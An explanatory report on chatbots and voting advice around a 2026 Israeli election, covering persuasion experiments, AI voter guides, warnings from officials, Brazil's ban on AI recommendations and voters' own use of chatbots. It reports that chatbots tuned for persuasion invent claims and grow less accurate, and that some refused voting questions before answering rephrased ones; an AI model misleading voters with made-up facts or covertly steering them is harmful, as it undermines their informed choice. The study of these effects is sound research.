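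Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put some on their guard, but it also means they had agreed to listen. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, said in an interview that the big challenge would be getting people to talk to such bots outside the laboratory, Ynetnews reported.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* at the same time, reports a larger set of experiments about policies instead of candidates. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The newest models dated from the first half of 2025.

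Participants used a percentage scale to rate their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation. The model had instructions to argue for a set position. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants needed only two turns to get their fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

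The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1, all much more than the 3.9 points in the American election experiment. A likely reason is that most Americans had settled views of Trump by 2024, while few people in Britain have firm opinions on the 707 policies.

Many reports of the *Science* paper mention a 25-point shift, which is an extreme case. Rand, an author of both papers, gave this figure in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) as the effect of the model most heavily optimised for persuasion on people who started out opposed. Opponents have more room to move, since someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can rise by only ten points.

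Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the chatbots to see which of them mattered:

- **Size.** A model with ten times the computing power behind its training was 1.6 points more persuasive on average.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.
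- **Personal information.** Giving the model the participant's views or background added 0.4 points on average and never more than one.
- **Strategy.** Telling the model to provide facts and evidence gave a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The weak effect of personal information is surprising, because much of the worry about AI in campaigns is about messages tailored to each voter, and a related fear is that a chatbot that knows its user will be unusually persuasive. Knowing the user may still change which party the chatbot suggests, but these experiments did not test that.

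The effect of later training matters more for campaigns. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A party could build something similar without a leading AI company's help.

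More persuasive settings tended to produce more claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy conversations could explain part of the link.

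The settings that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub. A voter talking to a highly persuasive chatbot would therefore get more information, but it would be less reliable, and the voter would have no easy way to tell which claims were true.

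### How long the effect lasts, and how old the models are

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after one of the experiments and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The conversation had moved opinions by roughly ten points, so about four points were left. If the American shift of 3.9 points faded at the same rate, about 1.5 points would remain after a month, and a conversation in late August would have had less effect on 27 October than one in the final week.

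In Britain, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction in American experiments. The two results may be compatible, because such a small difference takes a very large experiment to measure well. The British advantage was only about three points, and if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups of 500 people gives a margin of error of about that size.

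All these models were old by the time Israelis voted. The American election experiment used chatbots from 2024 or earlier. The *Science* paper's results on model size suggest that persuasiveness grows slowly, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that a company can change it considerably in seven months, perhaps without trying to.

More recent evidence suggests larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The result may not carry over to a candidate talking to voters at the door, because the conversations were typed, and producing relevant facts within seconds is a large advantage in that format.

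### What happens when users suspect bias

Two days before the Israeli vote, Kahan cited a *PNAS Nexus* study to balance survey figures on chatbot use. The study was most likely DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), which the journal had published on 9 October.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether chatbots lose influence once politicians accuse them of taking sides. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, then tried over three rounds to talk each person out of one such belief.

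Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training material favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning reduced the drop by 28%.

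People who had seen the warning wrote and argued more than those who had not. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22% of those who saw the warning reversed their view completely, compared with 34% of those who did not see it.

The 28% figure may understate how much the warning reduced the chatbot's effect. Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot, so the 1.20-point fall without a warning is only a before-and-after change. The researchers had also selected people who gave a mistaken answer, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time even without the chatbot. If this accounted for 0.2 points of the fall both with and without a warning, the chatbot's real effect without a warning was 1.0 points, and the warning removed 34% of it.

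The result suggests that an Israeli party could weaken, but not eliminate, chatbots' influence on its supporters by calling the chatbots biased. The experiment concerned economic beliefs on which experts broadly agree. There is no such consensus on whether to vote for Eisenkot, and a suspicious Likud voter might reject a chatbot's suggestion to do so altogether.

### Chatbots told to inform

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues built a chatbot that explains where parties stand without arguing for any of them. It works like a conversational voting advice application. Users name the issues they care about, the program retrieves passages from party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and the language model writes its answer from those passages.

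Macdonald (2026) describes the three experiments, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in December 2025. They involved nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 with no party affiliation. The largest, with 2,000 participants, took place close to the 2024 election. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues.

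The chatbot had little effect on which party participants preferred or how they intended to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same paper, also reports weaker effects on vote preferences and party evaluations than on knowledge.

Sevi suspects that polarisation discouraged young Americans from aligning with either party, and that Canadians might respond differently. Her reasoning applies even more to Israel, where a voter who learns that The Democrats are closer to their views than Together can switch lists without leaving their bloc. An unaffiliated American who learns which party is closer may still have to join a camp they dislike. Information that barely changes American votes could therefore change more Israeli ones, although nobody has tested this.

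Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide built from the records of Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections. The researchers tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, and those who used it rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings measure users' confidence in the guide, and people who need a guide are not well placed to spot its mistakes.

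Users of the guide also reported a stronger intention to turn out to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). A guide that raises turnout could affect a result if the people it brings to the polls mostly favour one side. But people tend to overstate their intention to vote, and a friendly chatbot that has just explained the ballot may make them more likely to overstate it.

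### Chatbots compared with web search

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested ordinary chatbots without a special database. They assigned 584 British participants to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and 563 to a search engine. Each person rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Participants then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again.

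The researchers used the two topics that each person didn't research to estimate how much their answers would have changed anyway, and the search group to estimate how much they would have learned without a chatbot. They could then estimate how much research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones, and whether using a chatbot widened it more than searching did.

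Research widened the gap by 0.26 units on the statistical model's scale. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (95% interval: −0.09 to +0.13). Chatbot users also finished faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

The paper's title describes chatbots as just as effective as search, which matches the best estimate, but the interval is too wide to establish that. The researchers had decided in advance that any difference smaller than 0.05 was negligible. By the usual rule, the two methods count as equivalent only if the whole interval falls within that range, and this one extends beyond it on both sides. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The trial does make it unlikely that chatbots left people worse informed than before.

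Researching a topic also moved participants towards progressive views on it, by nearly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The material that people find with either tool is a simpler explanation than left-wing bias in AI, though an experiment that tested only chatbots would have seemed to show such bias.

In a separate trial with 1,711 participants, the team instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing opinion or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed the result. This seems to contradict the *Science* experiments, which share two authors with the trial, but the randomly chosen side agreed with the user half the time, so opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the average. The participants were also looking up facts, and people with a question to answer can steer a conversation away from attempts to persuade them.

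AISI says its work was limited to one country, one election, a few models and short sessions, and that newer models may behave differently.

### Which experiment resembles an Israeli's question

The persuasion experiments measure what a party might achieve with its own chatbot, instructed to win votes for a candidate such as Netanyahu or Eisenkot. An Israeli who asked ChatGPT in October which party list suited them was not using a chatbot with such instructions. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold typed conversations with voters.

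Unlike Sevi's chatbot, ChatGPT was also not restricted to party platforms. Her results show what a carefully built tool can do, but not what happens when a general chatbot relies on old training material or recommends a party list that has withdrawn from the election.

The UK trial comes closest to everyday use, because people put their own questions to ordinary commercial chatbots. It also matches what people usually ask for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of requests in political conversations. An Israeli who asked a chatbot how the parties had voted on the draft law would have been using it much as the British participants did.

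None of these experiments tested what happens when people ask a chatbot whom to vote for. The reasons a chatbot gives for its choice can turn a neutral answer into a one-sided case full of facts, the style that persuaded people most in the *Science* experiments. The person asking also wants an answer, unlike a Trump supporter whom researchers have paired with a pro-Harris chatbot, and is probably less sure of their vote. The effect on those who ask could therefore be larger than in Sevi's experiments, even if nobody designed the chatbot to persuade.

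Researchers could run a direct test by randomly assigning undecided Israelis to ask a chatbot for a recommendation, fill in a matching questionnaire or do neither, then asking them after the election how they voted. For a list with Yashar's level of support, about 2,800 people in each group would give a margin of error of two percentage points on the difference between any two groups. That is far fewer people than took part in the *Science* experiments.

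### What it could mean in seats

Without such a test, arithmetic can at least show which assumptions matter. One of the Knesset's 120 seats is about 0.83% of the vote. The change in a list's seats is then roughly

120 × a × s × (r − b)

where a is the share of voters who ask a chatbot, s is the share of those who follow its advice, r is the share of these followers whom the chatbot sends to the list, and b is the share of them who were going to vote for it anyway.

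If 25% of voters ask a chatbot for voting advice, one in ten of them follow it, and all the followers switch to the same list from other lists, that list gains 120 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 1 = 3 seats. If only 3% ask, the share of Americans who had sought suggestions on how to choose, the gain is 0.36 of a seat.

The estimate of three seats is near the upper limit because it assumes that everyone The Jerusalem Post described as considering AI would actually use it. The assumption that one in ten would follow the advice is also generous, since it matches Ynetnews' reading of experiments in which the chatbot was trying to win votes. If one in 50 followed the advice, the estimate would fall to 0.6 seats.

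The least realistic assumption is that everyone switches to the same list. When Kahan gave four chatbots the same voter's opinions, two put Yashar first, one put Together first and one put The Democrats first. Suppose voters use the four chatbots equally, 25% ask and one in ten follow the advice. Suppose also that all the followers come from the opposition's four lists, in proportion to the seats those lists won.

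| List | Followers sent to it (r) | Followers who already backed it (b) | Change in seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashar | 50% | 44% | +0.19 |
| Together | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| The Democrats | 25% | 17% | +0.25 |
| Yisrael Beytenu | 0% | 15% | −0.44 |

No list gains more than a quarter of a seat, and the bloc as a whole gains nothing. If 3% ask instead of 25%, the largest change in the table falls to about a twentieth of a seat.

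Voters do not use the four chatbots equally, and ChatGPT is by far the most popular in Israel. If all these followers had asked ChatGPT and it had recommended Yashar to every one of them, the list would have gained 1.7 seats, all from its allies. In the Japanese election experiment that APARC described, models from different companies recommended the same party to most left-wing voters, so this kind of concentration can happen even when voters use different chatbots. But a right-wing voter would normally get a right-wing suggestion, so chatbots would probably need a strong and consistent lean to move three seats from one bloc to the other.

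The formula does not hold near the 3.25% electoral threshold. If 3% of voters ask a chatbot and one in ten of them switch to the same list, that list gains 0.3% of the vote, or about 17,000 ballots in 2026. This would lift a list from 3.1% to 3.4%, and from no seats to about four. The smallest lists to enter the Knesset in October won six seats each, so losing 0.3% of the vote would not have pushed any of them out.

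## Whether voters should ask and chatbots should answer: advice and rules

The Israel Internet Association published a voter guide along with the survey. As The Jerusalem Post summarised it, the guide recommends using chatbots for research, comparison and fact-checking, and advises against asking them "Who should I vote for?"

The association's reasons are that a chatbot may rely on old or partial information, present an interpretation as fact, leave out context, or invent credible-sounding facts, quotations and sources.

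All of these errors can spoil a comparison too. If a chatbot misstates a party's position on conscription, both its comparison and its recommendation will be wrong. But a voter can check the comparison more easily, because parliamentary records show whether a list voted against a conscription law. A recommendation also depends on how much weight conscription gets against the cost of living, and a chatbot may never disclose the weights it used. This difference is a better reason to follow the association's advice than the general unreliability of chatbots.

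### The four suggested prompts

The association offers four prompts to use instead, shortened here.

| Suggested prompt | Error it guards against | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the parties on an issue, with a current source for every claim and facts kept apart from interpretation | Old information, unsupported claims, opinion presented as fact | Invented sources, or a party left out |
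| Give the parties' positions on an issue and the official sources for them | Hearsay and rivals' descriptions | Vague or flattering party material |
| Present the main arguments for and against a policy without recommending a position | An open push towards one side | A strong case for one side and a weak one for the other |
| Suggest questions for comparing the candidates fairly | The voter's own blind spots | Questions that happen to favour one party |

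The first prompt should help with problems such as the recommendation of a list that had withdrawn, provided the chatbot searches the web. Asking for a source for every claim may lead to more invented sources, because a language model can generate a plausible web address the same way it generates a plausible sentence. Shahar received dead links in her test for Ynet even though she hadn't asked for a source for every claim.

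A missing party is harder to spot than a bad link. With 38 lists in the race, a chatbot will nearly always compare only a few, and its footnotes won't show which ones it skipped. The easiest remedy is to choose lists from the Central Elections Committee's official register and ask the chatbot to compare those.

Official sources establish what a party promises, but they are a poor guide to what it will give up in coalition talks. They can also be hard to recognise, and models in the Japanese audit sometimes labelled party pages as news.

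The third prompt avoids a verdict, but the answer may still be slanted. Fact-heavy arguments were the most persuasive kind in the British experiments, so a one-sided list of facts could sway a reader without recommending anything. A voter can check for this by asking again about the opposite policy. If the case against annexation is much weaker in the first answer than in the second, the wording of the question has shaped the answer.

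The last prompt may be the most useful, because an answer made up of questions contains few facts that could be wrong. The choice of questions still matters, for the same reason that the choice of statements matters in a voting advice application.

Above all, the association tells voters to open the sources and check that they exist, are current and support the claims. Comparing five lists on four issues produces 20 claims, which would take 40 minutes to check at two minutes each. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, a voter who skipped the checks would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being given at least one wrong claim. A voter who has narrowed the choice to two lists can save time by checking only the claims on which those two differ.

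Checking that every link works and supports its claim won't reveal a one-sided selection, because all the links may still lead to sites from one political camp. The guide's general advice on false information, to see who is behind a report and compare several sources, addresses this problem better than any of the prompts.

### The elections committee's warning

According to Ettinger's report, Dean Livne, the acting director-general of the Central Elections Committee, said on 12 October, 15 days before the election, that people should not consult AI about their vote. Speaking at a conference organised by Ynet and the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, he said that each attempt from a different profile would get a different, partly biased answer because chatbots scan the internet without distinguishing true information from false.

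Walla reported that a senior committee official warned more broadly about political bias and the misuse of personal data, and called on companies to avoid giving voting recommendations. The official may have been Livne, but in the remarks Ettinger quotes, Livne doesn't mention personal data or ask companies to do anything.

The committee is an autonomous official body, as The Jerusalem Post notes, so a warning from Livne, its acting director-general, carries weight. But the warning was not binding, and voters and companies that ignored it broke no rule. The campaign's binding rulings came from Sohlberg, the committee's chairman.

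A chatbot should give a religious nationalist and a social democrat different suggestions. It would be wrong to give different suggestions to two people with the same opinions because of their age, language or past conversations. Livne's remarks don't distinguish between these cases. Kahan's test supports a stronger version of the warning, because the opinions stayed the same and the advice still differed between chatbots.

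Livne's explanation is also too broad. It applies to search engines, which can't distinguish true claims from false ones either, and he did not tell voters to stop using them. But a search engine lists its sources side by side, while a chatbot blends them into one answer in which a party's press release and a court ruling can sound alike.

Privacy has received less attention than bias, but it may be the better argument against asking a chatbot for a recommendation. To get useful advice, a voter has to tell a company what they think about religion, the army and the courts. The association's prompts reveal much less, since someone who asks how the parties differ on the draft reveals only an interest in the draft. In a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a Baltimore voter named Rikki Powers was happy to upload a photograph of his blank ballot,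 but said he would never tell an AI how he had voted.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters*, the Dutch data protection authority had already told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice in the 2025 parliamentary election. It could point to a study in which popular chatbots greatly over-recommended two of 15 parties, which gave voters something specific to guard against. Livne could have made his warning more useful by naming the chatbots and parties he had in mind, but an election official who did so two weeks before a vote would have been accused of taking sides.

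### Whether the companies responded

Livne had met some of the companies eight days earlier. Israel National News' Hebrew site reported that on 4 October he, Sohlberg and President Herzog discussed the election with representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. The companies described how they identify AI-made content, limit impersonation and false information about voting procedures, and disrupt coordinated influence campaigns. They were also directing users to the committee's official website and accounts, and said they were willing to keep cooperating.

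None of these measures concerned voting recommendations. The companies named did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which make three of the four chatbots that Kahan tested. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the chatbot that most Israelis use. The meeting was about social networks and search, where problems had arisen in earlier campaigns.

The meeting took place before the warning, so it wasn't a reply to it. Ettinger's report doesn't include a response from any company. On election day, Globes reported that TikTok, Meta and Google were tightening enforcement and working with the committee, but these efforts targeted deepfakes, impersonating accounts and foreign interference.

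Sohlberg also told the companies that the committee had to protect freedom of expression, privacy and open political discussion as well as the election. A ban on voting advice would be hard to reconcile with freedom of expression, because the person asking wants the answer and nobody else sees it.

Israeli law offers little guidance on chatbots that advise voters. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*, an opinion article that describes the chatbot as a new kind of political consultant, argues that the election laws are outdated and never defined interference for the digital age. Section 122 of the Knesset Elections Law, on electoral corruption, prohibits influencing voters with curses, ostracism, boycotts and amulets, and the article asks what the amulets of 2026 are. An over-trusted chatbot is like an amulet in that its only authority is what the voter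 gives it. But people hand out amulets to win votes, while a company whose chatbot answers a voter's question may not care who wins.

### Brazil's ban

On 2 March, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved rules on AI for the October general election, according to Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. The rules forbid AI tools from giving recommendations, rankings or opinions on candidates and parties, even when a user asks for them, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

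The ban is strict because it applies even when users ask. Without that wording, a company could have complied by making sure its chatbot never raised the subject first.

In January, the court's president, Justice Cármen Lúcia, had warned that chatbots could cause "contamination" of the vote. The court feared hidden bias, mistakes in classifying users' political views, and commercial influence, according to SunMedia. The Japanese audit's results on the Communist Party and on foreign workers partly support the first two fears. On commercial influence, firms already sell advice on getting chatbots to mention a client, and American campaign strategists have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots prefer, such as bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

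Compliance was poor at first. The Star reported that in mid-April, six months before the vote, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. Richter describes the rules as applying to candidates and parties, over whom an electoral court has obvious power. A ban on chatbot advice works only if it also binds the companies that run the chatbots, many of which are abroad.

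*Boca de IA* (2026), by the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro, describes tests that could measure the ban's effect. In March, before the rule took effect, the institute asked AI systems whom to vote for, and it asked again in May, about two months after it did. The May report is in a case file of Brazil's federal prosecution service, so prosecutors at least had evidence about the chatbots' behaviour before the campaign's final months.

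A change between March and May might not be due to the rule, because companies update their models all the time. Asking the same models on the same dates about an election in another country would help separate the two causes. Neither the institute's May test nor AFP's April report shows how chatbots behaved when Brazilians voted in October.

In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) judged the resolution as a whole to be a mix of important advances and problematic points. They work for three Brazilian civil society organisations that one might have expected to welcome tough rules on AI.

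### Telling a recommendation from a comparison

The Brazilian resolution (TSE, 2026) bans new AI-made content showing a candidate from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, even if the content is labelled. This rule is easy to apply because an official needs to know only when the content appeared, whether AI made it and whether it shows a candidate. The ban on recommendations is harder to apply because it requires a judgement about what an answer means to its reader.

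Suppose an Israeli says the draft is the issue that will decide their vote and asks a chatbot about lists A, B and C.

- "Vote for A" is a recommendation.
- "A matches your views by 92%, B by 75% and C by 40%" is a ranking.
- "Of the three, only A wants to draft ultra-Orthodox men" is a statement of fact.
- An alphabetical table of the three lists' positions is a comparison.

The third answer gives this voter the same advice as the first. A court could ban it only by banning true statements about what parties want, or by making a sentence's legality depend on what the user had said earlier. The voter can also turn the table into a ranking by counting the matching positions, and chatbots would do the counting if the voter replaced the parties' names with letters.

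Choosing which lists to compare is also a judgement. A chatbot that compares three of the 38 lists in effect ranks those three above the rest, even if it arranges them alphabetically. Including all 38 would avoid this, but few people would read so long an answer.

The Brazilian wording also covers methods that voters can inspect. If a chatbot asked a fixed set of questions, showed its table of party positions and added up the matches, the result would still be a ranking by an AI tool. The ban apparently wouldn't cover a voting advice application that made the same calculation without a language model.

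Despite these difficulties, a ban on direct answers would have some effect, since most people who want advice probably ask for it directly. But anyone who knew how to rephrase a question would still get advice, so the ban would work mainly on the least practised users. An alternative is to leave the answers legal and test them. A regulator could give each chatbot the official positions of every serious party, as the Hungarian audit did with two, and publish how often it identified the right party. Companies would then have a reason to fix errors, whereas a ban would only encourage them to hide the advice in a comparison.

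### What the companies' chatbots do

The companies already restrict voting advice to some extent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to avoid political questions that could expose biases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic says in the same article that Claude's answers should be balanced and help users make up their own minds without steering them towards one view, and that it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. xAI's Grok has refused least often, and it refused none of the invented voters in the main Japanese test.

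Anthropic's principle clearly rules out telling every user to vote Democratic. It is less clear whether a chatbot may tell a user who has already stated a viewpoint which candidate fits it, since that might count as steering the user or as helping them reach a conclusion.

Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but it declined. She then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude described each race. She particularly wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the mayoral primary, where the top two candidates would advance. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor.

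That advice may have been wrong given her own goal of keeping Pratt out of the top two. Both of the other candidates had to beat him, so a vote helped most if it went to the one more at risk of finishing behind him, and Bass was the right choice only if she was that candidate. Both women advanced and Pratt lost.

Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, also had to ask ChatGPT twice which candidate for governor was the most libertarian. It declined to answer at first, then suggested Brad Raffensperger after Johnson told it to rely on voting history.

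Although both voters got an answer within minutes, the refusals did make them supply a criterion. Johnson's second question was better than his first because it asked about voting history, which he could have checked. A chatbot could achieve the same thing more honestly by asking the user which issues matter and what evidence to use, whereas a plain refusal leaves the user to guess that a different wording will work.

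### The case for asking

People who defend asking a chatbot argue that, without one, voters are more likely to follow a party label, copy a friend's choices, pick a familiar name or leave part of the ballot blank than to spend days studying every candidate. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since most voters will not spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search instead, but the tools had become more accurate.

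Chatbots can save voters a lot of time. Powers estimated that he had spent 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour on this one, including checking some of the links. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor as well as the lesser races. He told Claude his values, narrowed the governor's race to two Democrats, asked about strategy and finished the whole ballot in under half an hour. He called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

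David Rand, the persuasion researcher, used a safer method. Before a school board election, he gave an AI an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. The answer was based on the candidates' own words, and he could replay any passage he doubted. Friends who followed local politics more closely agreed with his choices, though friends often have similar politics.

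None of this shows that the voters chose well. Siebelink felt informed, but he could not easily notice what Claude had left out. Johnson said he felt a bit lazy and was not sure that everything was correct. Rand warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases and describe candidates from their point of view. Velez thought the tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

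Someone who defends asking chatbots for voting advice can accept all of these criticisms and still be right, because other sources have similar flaws. Newspapers also give more space to loud candidates, and friends mirror each other's biases. The relevant comparison is between the chatbot and whatever the voter would have used instead, which for an obscure judicial or school board race is often close to nothing.

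Chatbots could have more power over elections than friends or newspapers do. A newspaper's endorsement is public, so critics can attack it, whereas a chatbot gives its advice in millions of private conversations. If many voters deferred to the same few systems, a small change in training could shift many votes in one direction, and the company could describe the change as an improvement to its advice. This risk arises only when very many people ask chatbots for voting advice, so a person who asks once about a school board loses little by ignoring it.

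### From a long American ballot to one Israeli list

An Israeli casts one vote in one national contest, so AI could save much less time. If Powers' ballot had 30 contests, his 20 hours came to 40 minutes for each. An Israeli could spend the same 40 minutes on the Knesset election without any AI, or several times as long in one evening.

Information about the main Israeli lists is also easier to find. National media cover them for months, while a candidate for a county office may have a single web page. A chatbot's advantage over voters' other options is greatest in obscure races, and on Israel's national ballot only the smallest of the 38 lists are comparably obscure.

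Bad advice also does more harm in Israel, because the ballot has only one contest. On a ballot with 30 contests, bad advice about one leaves the other 29 votes unaffected.

The difficulty of choosing among similar options does carry over. Siebelink's last two candidates were both Democrats, and an Israeli might similarly hesitate between Yashar and Together. That voter could follow Rand's example by giving a chatbot both platforms and a recording of each leader's interview, then asking where the parties differ and which passage supports each claim. This avoids most of the problems with old training material and one-sided websites. It also fits the association's advice, since the voter asks for a comparison and decides how much each difference matters.

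The strategic questions carry over less well. Judging whether a small list will pass the 3.25% threshold requires the latest polls, and whether a leader will sit in government with a rival depends on negotiations that have not begun. A chatbot can explain the threshold and look up the polls, but on coalitions it can only repeat what politicians have promised, and Israeli voters usually already know how reliable those promises are.
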